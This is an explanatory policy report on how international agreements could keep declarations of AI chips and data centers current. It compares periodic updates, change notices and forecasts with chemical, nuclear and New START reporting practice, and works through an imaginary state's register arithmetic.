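# Keeping Declarations of AI Compute Current: Periodic Updates, Transfer Notices and Early Notice of New Data Centers

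## Why a declaration of AI compute goes out of date

A declaration of AI compute is a formal statement in which a government tells other governments, or an international body, which AI chips and data centers it has and where they are. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast internal networks. Governments that agreed to limit or monitor AI development would need to know where these chips are. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons rely on declarations for a similar purpose, but the stock of AI chips grows and moves much faster than most arsenals.

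In this report, a Party is a state that has joined the agreement. The verification body is the organization, or the other Parties acting together, that receives and checks declarations. The register is the itemized list inside a declaration, and later reports amend it.

### What a government would declare

For chips, the register would list the type, number, location, and an identifier such as the serial number. The type matters because chips differ widely in speed, so the number alone is a poor guide to capacity. For data centers, the register would list the site and the electrical power available there.

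Analysts add up the capacity of different AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organization Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100's peak rate is 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

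Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy, because real performance can differ from paper specifications. *AI chips* gives an example from November 2026, when 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6-fold. This is a good reason for declarations to record chip types and numbers, and for the verification body to calculate the H100-equivalent total. If the Parties later changed the formula, they would need a new conversion table but no new declarations.

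The usual measure of a data center is its power draw in megawatts (MW). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, estimates that a gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts, is enough for around a million American homes. Epoch AI puts a site's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and the building add their own load. By that rule, four chips in Epoch AI's published sales table need very different amounts of power for the same computing capacity.

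| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Rated power of the chip | Site power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 W | about 2.5 kW |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 400 W | about 2.3 kW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 700 W | about 1.4 kW |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 380 W | about 0.8 kW |

Inspectors can use the last column as a rough cross-check. A site that reports A100s equivalent to 50,000 H100s should draw about 125 MW at full load. If it never draws more than 50 MW, either many of the chips are idle or the entry is wrong.

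### Why governments might want one

The most detailed case for a register comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Its methods would include mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring and short-notice inspections. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

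Some arithmetic shows why the limit is so low. Sixteen H100s at their peak 8-bit rate perform about 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^24 operations in almost exactly a year. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would need about 14 hours. Real training is slower because chips do not sustain their peak rate, but even after a large correction the larger cluster would need only days. Under such a rule, a register of a million H100-equivalents that is one percent short omits enough hardware to break the central limit of 10^24 operations within a week or so.

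In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states may have to forgo deals they would otherwise want if they cannot check each other's compliance, and that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Their main scheme for regulating data centers relies on special verification hardware in the buildings and a jointly verified data center for confidential checks, so it works only if the Parties know which buildings to equip. They also assume, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a register of only the giant data centers would miss much of the relevant compute.

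Mauricio Baker and co-authors proposed a third scheme in 2025, with six overlapping layers of checks that range from security features in the chips to whistleblower programs.

Outside monitoring currently gives governments an incomplete or imprecise substitute for declarations. Epoch AI's explorer, which uses satellite images and building permits, covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its sales estimates cover more compute but are less precise, with most 90% confidence intervals extending to about 1.5 times the central figure in either direction. For a country with a million H100-equivalents, an interval of that width would run from roughly 670,000 to 1.5 million.

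### Party A and its register

Party A, an imaginary state, declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents at 20 sites on 1 January. The sites draw about 1 GW in total, or roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which is plausible for a fairly modern mix of chips according to the table above. The average site holds 50,000 H100-equivalents and draws 50 MW. In this example, Party A's stock doubles in a year.

The declaration may be perfectly honest and accurate on the day. Seven kinds of change then begin to make it wrong.

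- Delivery: a supplier brings 8,000 new chips to one of the sites, and from that day the register's count for the site is too low.
- Transfer: an operator moves chips to another site, owner or country, so that the world total may still be right while the entry for their location or owner is wrong.
- Failure: chips break and technicians pull them out or swap them, which leaves serial numbers on the list for hardware that no longer works.
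- Resale: an owner sells older chips second-hand, and the new holder does not appear in the register at all.
- Rental: the chips stay in place under the same owner, but a customer somewhere else on the network now uses them.
- New site: a company builds a data center on land for which the register has no entry.
- Converted site: the owner of a building that already has a large power supply, such as a cryptocurrency mine, fills it with AI chips.

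Renting compute is common but easy to overlook because nothing physical changes. As of 2026, OpenAI relied on capacity rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A register of owners would list those three companies but not OpenAI.

Unreported transfers also leave traces in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade data cannot prove smuggling, but if both countries had filed declarations, the gap would have been the first thing to ask about.

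Declarations need to define delivery. Epoch AI counts chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are running yet. A Party that counted only running chips would report a smaller number for the same stock, and two Parties using different definitions would appear to disagree about shipments between them.

### How fast the stock grows

Epoch AI estimates that customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, so Party A would hold about a fifteenth of that total. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

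These figures measure additions, while a register lists the stock. But when additions grow steadily for several years, the stock eventually grows at about the same rate, because recent shipments make up most of it. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Party A's doubling is therefore a cautious assumption. The January register covers half of Party A's year-end stock if that stock doubles over the year, and 40% if it grows 2.5-fold.

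With steady growth, Party A holds about 1.41 million H100-equivalents by 1 July, 41% more than it declared. An outside observer whose January estimate had an upper bound of 1.5 million would see nothing wrong. Over the year, Party A adds an average of about 2,700 H100-equivalents a day. At that rate, it takes under four days to add the 10,000 in the earlier calculation and 18 days to add as much as its average site holds.

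As chips become more powerful, total computing capacity grows faster than the number of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. The combined capacity of the chips shipped each quarter doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The third-quarter shipments alone had twice the capacity of Party A's declared stock.

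The record for computing capacity at a single data center has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI traces it from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, probably because newer chips do more computing per watt. A verification body that tracked only electricity would therefore underestimate the growth in compute.

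In the same table, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents on 23 December 2025 and 690,000 on 23 March 2026. A declaration dated 1 January would have been 220,000 short for that site by late March. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin went from zero in late January to 450,000 by mid-April, so the same declaration would have shown no chips there. These are outside estimates and the exact dates are uncertain, but even if they were off by a few weeks, the declaration would still have gone out of date within months. Epoch AI also finds that the largest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years.

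### Three kinds of report

Parties can update a register in three ways. A periodic update is a new declaration made on a fixed date, whether or not anything has changed. For example, Party A might file a complete new register every 1 January. An event-driven notice is due within a set time after a named event, such as within 30 days after chips arrive at a site. An advance notice is due before an event, such as a shipment abroad or the start of construction.

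Periodic updates, transfer notices and advance notices differ mainly in reporting lag, the time between a change and the verification body learning of it. Suppose 8,000 chips reach one of Party A's sites on 15 January. With only an annual update, the verification body learns of them 351 days later. With a 30-day notice, it learns by 14 February. With an advance notice, it knows before the chips ship and can ask to see the delivery. Shorter lags require more filings and reveal more about commercial and military plans. Governments will not accept these burdens equally for every kind of change, and some changes, such as chip failures, cannot be reported in advance.

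### No agreement yet requires a declaration

No known agreement obliges a state to declare its AI chips or data centers. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have only begun to talk about AI incidents. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It was still unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Reuters reported in November that the channel was not yet working.

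The channel is a kind of event-driven notice in which one government tells the other when something goes wrong. Its stated purpose is to keep serious incidents from escalating, which doesn't require a list of chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The most specific addition was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described to CNBC, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

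Trump's statements suggest that he is unlikely to support a register at present. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI. Speaking to reporters in September about sharing with China, he said: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Washington would have far more to disclose than Beijing, which helps to explain his reluctance. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two presidents expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

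## Setting the reporting calendar

Negotiators deciding how often Parties must renew their registers would probably start from older treaties. Governments report once a year on chemical plants, which change slowly, and every month on nuclear material, which moves in and out of plants all the time. An AI agreement needs an interval that suits a stock of compute that may double in a year.

### The chemical weapons calendar

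The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 member states to report on civilian industry that handles dangerous chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the reports and sends inspectors. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, while companies often make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

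A state reports on each year twice, once in advance and once afterwards. For Schedule 2 plants, the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets three deadlines:

- a forecast of the coming year's activity, at least 60 days before the year begins;
- a report on past activity, within 90 days after the year ends;
- a declaration of any activity planned after the forecast went in, at least five days before that activity begins.

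For 2026, the forecast was due on 1 November 2025 and the report on past activity is due on 31 March 2027. If a company decided in June 2026 to make an extra batch, its government had to declare it five days before production started. Schedule 3 plants follow the same timetable, but Schedule 1 facilities must send their forecasts a month earlier, 90 days before the year begins.

Two of the timing rules would also work well for chips. Plants report past activity as whole-year totals, so they cannot hide production by stopping on the day of a count. A Schedule 2 plant must also keep reporting if it passed the size threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, even if it has since shrunk. If a chip register recorded only the chips in a hall on 31 December, operators would be tempted to move hardware out for the week. Asking for the largest number held at any time in the period, as well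 as the number on the last day, would remove most of that temptation.

### The biological and nuclear calendars

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members instead exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as research centers, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. States can also use a short form to mark "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", and those that mark the second give the year of their last full declaration. *How to submit*, a guide from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small United Nations office that collects the reports, tells governments to meet the deadline whenever possible but adds that a late report is much better than none.

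The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a faster reporting calendar. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state divides its nuclear sites into accounting zones and measures the material that enters and leaves each one. When the amount in a zone changes, the state must report the change within 30 days after the end of that month. If a fuel plant receives uranium on 3 March, for example, the state must report it by 30 April. Within 30 days of each physical stocktaking, the state must also send a balance comparing the material it should have with the material it found.

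States that also accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement first published in 1997, must report on more of their nuclear industry, though less often. They update most of this information by 15 May each year, and if nothing has changed, they must confirm that in writing. They report exports of certain equipment within 60 days after each quarter ends. They also send general plans for their nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

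The monthly reports record changes in material that could go into a bomb, and the yearly ones describe buildings, research and plans. An AI agreement could divide its register the same way, with frequent updates to chip numbers and yearly updates to site plans, ownership and power supply.

### How many states file, and how late

The chemical treaty has the best public filing record of the three. For activities in 2024, 69 states with something to report filed by the 31 March 2025 deadline and another 21 filed later, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Of the states that filed, 77% were on time. For activities in 2025, 66 states met the deadline.

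The punctuality rate depends on when it is calculated. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gave 83% for the 2024 reports, because it covered only the states that had filed by the end of May. Seven more reports came in over the following ten months. Ten of the 21 late reports were no more than 30 days late. Kuwait's came last, on 30 March 2026, 364 days after the deadline and one day before the next report was due.

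Most governments file close to the deadline. Of the 69 states that filed on time in 2025, about 40 finished in the last week of March, according to the OPCW's tables. Some sent classified material by diplomatic pouch, which OPCW (2026) cites as a cause of delays in filing. If an AI agreement allowed 90 days to file, the verification body should expect most registers to arrive around day 85.

Forecasts are more punctual. By 1 November 2025, 38 states had sent forecasts for 2026 at Schedule 2 and 3 plants, including three that expected nothing declarable, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). Belgium and Türkiye followed within four days. Two states had also been late the year before (OPCW, 2025). Much of the difference is probably because only about 40 states file these forecasts, and they include most of the large chemical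 producers, whose officials have done it many times.

The United States, China and Russia filed their reports on past activity on time in both years. The late filers for 2024 were mostly smaller states, but they included Ireland (two days late) and Singapore (four days late), both important locations for data centers. A few days' delay matters little for an annual report on chemicals.

The chemical treaty also requires each state to file its first declaration within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for it. At the end of May 2025, Tonga had still not done so. The OPCW responds to late declarations mainly with reminders, offers of help and published lists of which states have filed. In 2007 its governing council also asked states that expect to be late to warn it as early as possible.

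Participation in the biological exchange is much weaker. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the member states filed. Members disagree about whether they must take part or are only encouraged to, and no office has the job of summarizing the reports. *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, a journal study of the exchange, finds that it has made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, partly because of low participation and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The two treaties have similar yearly calendars, so the difference in their records must have other causes. The chemical treaty imposes a clear legal duty to report, and the OPCW reads the reports and uses them to choose sites for inspection.

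### How far behind a register falls

If Party A's stock doubles in a year at a steady rate, the number of chips missing from its register after *d* days, as a share of the declared stock, is

2^(d/365) − 1.

After 90 days this comes to 19%, or about 186,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly four of Party A's average sites.

These figures assume that Party A counts its chips and files the result on the same day. In practice, a government needs time to collect and check returns, and the information in the register gets older in the meantime. Under the chemical weapons rules, a report on the situation at 31 December is due by 31 March. Just before the next report arrives a year later, the newest information is about 455 days old. The table repeats this calculation for several calendars.

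| Calendar | Age of the newest count just before the next arrives | Missing chips, as a share of the declared stock |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 30 days to file (as for nuclear material) | about 61 days | 12% |
| Every 90 days, filed at once | 90 days | 19% |
| Every 90 days, 30 days to file | 120 days | 26% |
| Every half-year, filed at once | about 182 days | 41% |
| Yearly, filed at once | 365 days | 100% |
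| Yearly, 90 days to file (as for chemicals) | 455 days | 137% |
| Yearly, due 15 April (as for biology) | 470 days | 144% |

Declarations on a 90-day calendar with a 30-day allowance are more than twice as far out of date as those on a monthly calendar with the same allowance. Cutting the allowance often takes less work than shortening the interval, because it requires no extra stocktaking.

Negotiators can also choose the largest gap they will accept and calculate the interval from it. For Party A, a gap of at most 20% allows 96 days between counts, 10% allows 50 days, and 5% allows 26. Faster growth shortens these intervals. If Party A's stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, the rate at which world chip additions have been growing, the gap would reach 25% under a 90-day calendar, and keeping it under 20% would require an update every 73 days. An interval fixed for decades could easily become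 wrong, so it would be sensible to let the Parties revise it as growth speeds up or slows down.

Unregistered chips can do work for as long as they stay unregistered, so the time they spend off the register matters as well as the size of the gap at its widest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data center shows what its chips have been doing and argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. This calculation leaves out chips that are not on the register. If Party A filed each update without delay, it would accumulate about 162 million unregistered H100-equivalent days over a year with yearly updates, 86 million with half-yearly updates, 44 million with quarterly updates and 15 million with monthly updates.

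Even the smallest of these totals would, at peak speed, supply more than 2,000 times the computation that Scher and colleagues would allow in a single training run. A periodic calendar alone is not enough for a limit that low.

Chips also arrive in large batches, which a smooth curve doesn't show. With updates on 1 January and 1 April, a site that grew as fast as Microsoft's Fairwater could receive most of its chips before it appeared in any filing.

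### The first register

The chemical treaty gives a new member 30 days to make its first declaration, while the IAEA's Additional Protocol gives 180. An AI agreement might choose something in between, such as 120 days, because operators would need time to list serial numbers at every site and some governments would have to pass a law before they could demand the information. Members might then renew the register at least every 90 days.

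If Party A counted its chips on the day the agreement took effect and filed 120 days later, the register would arrive missing chips equal to 26% of the declared stock, or about 256,000 H100-equivalents. If the first renewal came 90 days later, the gap would reach 49% before it was corrected. The IAEA avoids most of this problem by fixing the date of the count as well as the filing deadline. A state's first report on its nuclear material must describe the stock on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and it is due within 30 days of that date. A chip agreement with a 120-day filing period could require the count to be no more than 30 days old when the register arrives, which would cut the gap on arrival to about 6%.

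The opening months are also a good time to hide chips, because the verification body has no earlier list to compare with. Scher and Thiergart propose establishing the starting stock through self-reports and physical inspections, or by monitoring chip factories, and then continuously tracking the known chips with cameras or secure location checks in the hardware. Under such a system, the periodic register would mainly catch mistakes in the continuous record. Many of the technical tools they discuss still need years of development, so an early agreement would depend much more on its reporting calendar.

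### A quarterly rule that the United States proposed

The United States came close to adopting a quarterly calendar. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It would have required companies to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. Companies would also have had to report if they had, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast internal networking. Reports would have been due 15 days after the end of each quarter, and companies would have had 30 days to answer any follow-up questions from the department.

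Two features of this design would be useful in an international agreement. Companies filed every three months but looked six months ahead, so each quarter would appear in two forecasts before the company reported on it. Officials could compare the forecasts with each other and with the result. The 15-day allowance was also far shorter than the chemical treaty's 90 days. The shorter allowance was realistic because the rule covered only a few large companies.

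The threshold of 10^20 operations a second equals about 50,500 H100s at their peak 8-bit rate, so an average Party A site, with 50,000 H100-equivalents, would fall just short and go unreported. An operator could also keep a site below the threshold on purpose. The proposal covered companies reporting to their own government, which could follow up with subpoenas or fines, but a foreign government has no such power over another state's companies.

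President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The rule therefore produced no filings from which to judge how companies would have coped.

### What filing costs

Britain's reporting under the chemical weapons treaty gives some idea of the work a yearly calendar involves. The office that handles the treaty deals with about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Most of them handle small amounts that Britain reports only as national totals. In 2025, 253 organizations supplied data for those totals, while 66 reported large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals and nine reported on Schedule 2 plants. Britain sent the OPCW its report for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 77 days after the year ended.

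Party A has only 20 sites, so its government would collect about 80 returns a year if each site reported every 90 days, or 240 if each reported monthly. Both figures are lower than the number of organizations that Britain contacts for its chemical returns. Large data-center operators also have strong commercial reasons to track which chips they own and where they are, so much of the information should already be in a database. The work of collecting returns is therefore a weak argument against a 90-day calendar for a state like Party A.

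Other objections to quarterly filing are stronger. Each return would list tens of thousands of chips, and a government that takes its declaration seriously would have to check samples against the hardware. Companies would object that quarterly numbers reveal how fast they are expanding and when they switch suppliers, and this information would be even more sensitive for military sites. If 100 states filed every 90 days, the verification body would have to process about 400 registers a year, compared with roughly 100 yearly reports of past activity at the OPCW.

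A lower reporting threshold would also add many more respondents. If the agreement covered every holder of more than 16 H100-equivalents, universities, hospitals and small firms would have to report, and most of them have never filed anything similar.

One option is to ask only large holders for frequent updates. A Party with 5,000 H100-equivalents that doubled its stock in a year would add 5,000, about as many as Party A adds in two days. If the agreement is concerned with the very largest training runs, a yearly report from the smaller Party is probably enough. Yearly reports would be risky under a limit of 10^24 operations, because even 5,000 H100-equivalents could reach that limit within days. Fifty Parties of this size could also together add 250,000 unregistered H100-equivalents in a year, more than Party A adds in 90 days.

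### What a forecast adds

A forecast can help the verification body track a party's stock more accurately without more frequent declarations. Suppose that on 1 January Party A also declares that it expects to install 186,000 H100-equivalents by the end of March, and lists the sites. The verification body can then estimate the stock on any day in that period. If the forecast is off by 10%, the unexplained difference at the end of March is about 19,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of the declared stock, compared with 19% with a register alone.

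The reporting calendar also affects what an inspector can conclude from finding unlisted chips. If the register is only updated every 90 days, 40,000 unlisted chips in a hall in February may have arrived since the last count, without Party A breaking any rule. Suppose Party A also had to forecast deliveries and declare any addition five days before it arrived, as the chemical treaty requires for extra production. Its declarations would then offer no innocent explanation for the chips, and it would have to account for them immediately.

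Chip forecasts would often be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as late deliveries, delayed electricity connections, and buyers changing their orders when a new chip comes out. A Party might also inflate its forecast on purpose. If Party A announced 300,000 H100-equivalents and openly installed 186,000, it could secretly install another 114,000, and an inspector who found some of them before the next register would assume they were part of the plan. A forecast is safe to rely on only if the next register explains each large difference and the Party corrects the forecast when its plans change.

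The forecast should therefore list sites and months, as the chemical forecasts list plants and expected production periods. A single national total for the year would help with inspection budgets but would give an inspector at a particular site almost nothing to check.

### Why an empty return is useful

A nil return is a report in which a state confirms that it has nothing to declare, or nothing new. The chemical treaty does not require one. For activities in 2024, 90 states had reported declarable activities by the end of March 2026 and 11 had volunteered a nil return. The other 92 members had sent neither. Most of these probably have no relevant industry, but the filing record alone does not show which of them have one and failed to report.

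The OPCW partly solves this by comparing declarations with the previous year's. In 2025 it contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024, and asked whether those activities were still declarable. This check works only for states that have filed before, so it would miss a country that built its first relevant plant in 2024 and did not declare it.

Many members of an AI agreement would have few or no large data centers, and some of them could acquire one quickly. If every Party had to file, a small state with nothing to report would spend perhaps an hour on its return, and the verification body could treat a missing return as a breach the day after the deadline. Falsely declaring that it has no chips is also more serious for a state than failing to file, because officials can excuse a missing form as an oversight, while an inspection or a customs record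 can disprove a signed statement.

A government can tick the biological treaty's "nothing new to declare" box with almost no effort, even if it has not checked. A better form for chips would require the Party to write out its current totals for each site, the date of its last physical count and the name of the responsible official. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is at least binding, so a state that reports no change under it is making a legal declaration.

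### Recognizing neglect

Neglect is easier to see in a chip register than in a yearly report on vaccine factories, because a chip register should almost always change between updates. A Party that declares exactly 40,000 H100-equivalents in four successive quarters may have bought no new chips, but its list of serial numbers should still change a little as technicians replace broken chips. If the whole list is identical a year later, someone most likely copied the old file.

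A state that misses successive deadlines without explanation is more worrying than one that gives warning. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore told the OPCW of difficulties before the March 2026 deadline, which gave it a chance to offer help. All three missed that deadline, and their 2025 filings were also late. On a 90-day calendar, delays quickly make the register less accurate. If Party A files one update 30 days late, its newest count is 120 days old, and its actual compute exceeds the registered amount by 26% instead of 19%. If the update were as late as Kuwait's report on 2024, the gap would be 137%.

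Comparing forecasts with later reports provides a third kind of evidence. If Party A forecasts 186,000 new H100-equivalents each quarter, and its registers show additions of exactly 186,000 each time, its officials are probably copying the forecasts into the registers. A Party that never corrects a forecast during the year deserves the same suspicion, since hardly any large building program runs exactly to plan. If deliveries fall well short of every forecast, the government may be inflating its forecasts to make room for undeclared chips.

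None of these patterns proves cheating, and most will be the result of an overstretched office. The verification body could send a reminder on the first day after a missed deadline, ask a written question after two weeks, and gain the right to visit one site of its choice after a month. The prospect of a visit would give a Party a good reason to file on time, even when its officials are busy.

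## Combining regular data exchanges with notices of each change

A register that governments update only on fixed dates becomes more outdated until the next filing. Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons closed most of that gap by also requiring a notice for each missile, launcher or bomber that moved or changed status. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such a system in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START, between the United States and Russia, simplified the rules and was in force from February 2011 to February 2026.

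### Six-monthly data and five-day notices

START and New START both required each side to send a full set of data within 30 days after the end of every six-month period. With these exchanges alone, the latest count would be about 212 days old just before the next one arrived. START therefore also required each side to report any change in the data within five days, giving the number and type of items, their location and the date. New START kept the five-day limit. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the result as a database of numbers, types and locations, with notices about the items in it and inspections to confirm the information.

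Certain events had their own notices. The U.S. Defense Department's published notice forms include separate ones for a missile leaving a factory, a transfer to or from a third state, and a bomber spending more than 24 hours at another location. A side converting or eliminating a weapon had to send a notice when it intended to start, another when it started and a third when it finished.

Each item also needed a unique identifier. START's change notices included one only for missiles on mobile launchers, which are the hardest to find again after they move. New START extended identifiers to every long-range missile and heavy bomber.

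The notices kept the count current, and the full exchanges allowed errors in it to be corrected. If an officer forgot to send one notice, every later total for that base would be off by one missile. At the next full exchange, the other side could compare the new list with its own running total and ask about the difference.

Some figures were updated only at the full exchange. The form for reporting a change in data had a field for a missile's identifier but none for its warheads, so warhead totals could be months old while the list of missiles was current to within a week.

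### One missile from factory to base

Suppose Russia builds a solid-fueled missile, ships it to a base and loads it into a launcher. The dates below are invented, but the forms and deadlines come from New START.

| Date | Event | Report | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The missile leaves the factory | Exit notice, at least 48 hours before, so by 8 March | The missile enters the system, with its type, identifier and factory |
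| 14 March | It arrives at the base | Change notice by 19 March | Missiles in storage at the base: +1 |
| 2 May | A crew loads it into a launcher | Change notice by 7 May | Missiles in storage: −1; deployed missiles: +1 |
| 1 September | A new six-month period begins | Full data exchange by 30 September | The missile appears in the base's list, and its warheads in the totals |

Russia has sent three notices about the missile and listed it once in the full data. If Russia later fired it in a test, it would send a launch notice before the test and a change notice afterward to remove the missile from the count.

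Two fields on the change form make these reports easy to follow. One gives the total number of items after the change, so the receiving side can check its own sum immediately. The other refers to earlier notices about the same event, so an analyst can trace one missile through several years of messages. Each notice has a number showing the country, the year, its place in that year's sequence and the type of form.

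Under *Administrative Tools*, a chapter of a U.S. Air Force instruction, base staff keep their own log of incoming and outgoing messages so that they can follow a movement from start to finish. For each message, they record the time of receipt, the type and number of the item and its expected arrival.

### How many notices and inspections

The United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notices under New START by 1 February 2023, along with 42 sets of six-monthly data, according to State Department totals in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. That is an average of about 2,100 notices a year, or nearly six a day.

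The two governments had also carried out 328 inspections. Each side could make 18 a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Nine years at the full quota would give 324 for the two sides together, so they appear to have used almost every inspection they were allowed until they stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of COVID-19.

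New START notices continued after inspections stopped. The two sides had exchanged 19,852 by around the tenth anniversary of the treaty's signing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. They exchanged nearly 5,600 more by February 2023, at roughly the same daily rate. During those three years, each side still received a current list but could not send anyone to check it.

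Inspectors tested the data by sampling. At a missile base, the host first declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which they could do for at most ten missiles a year. The host did not know in advance which missile they would choose. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) argues that this risk of exposure discouraged false declarations.

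### A running count for a Party A site

The same method gives an inspector a number to look for in a data center. The expected count is the number in the last full exchange, plus arrivals since then, minus departures. Suppose one Party A site declared 50,000 chips on 1 January, and by mid-March the government has reported 6,000 arrivals and 2,000 departures:

50,000 + 6,000 − 2,000 = 54,000.

The inspector should find 54,000 chips. If there are 56,000, the inspector can check serial numbers to find out why. If the extra 2,000 chips are the ones in the departure notice, the operator reported a shipment that did not happen, and another site may be claiming the same chips. If their serial numbers are not in the register, someone brought them in without reporting them.

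A correct count of 54,000 can still hide a violation, because an operator could send 500 registered chips to a secret site and replace them with 500 unregistered ones. In that case, 500 of the expected serial numbers would be missing and 500 unknown ones would be present. So the inspector needs to work out which serial numbers should be there as well as how many, by starting with the declared list, adding the chips that arrived and removing those that left.

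An inspector would not read all 54,000 serial numbers in one visit, but a random sample is enough to catch anything more than a small amount of cheating. If one percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector should pick entries from the list and look for those chips in the hall, which exposes unreported departures, and also pick chips in the hall and look for them on the list, which exposes unreported arrivals.

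A five-day reporting limit creates a small problem for inspections. If 4,000 chips arrived the day before a visit, the operator would still have four days to report them, so the inspector could find 58,000 chips, 4,000 more than declared, without any breach. The New START practice of making a declaration before the inspectors choose what to inspect offers a solution. The operator would update its count to the hour the inspectors arrive, and the reporting limit would then no longer excuse any unreported chips.

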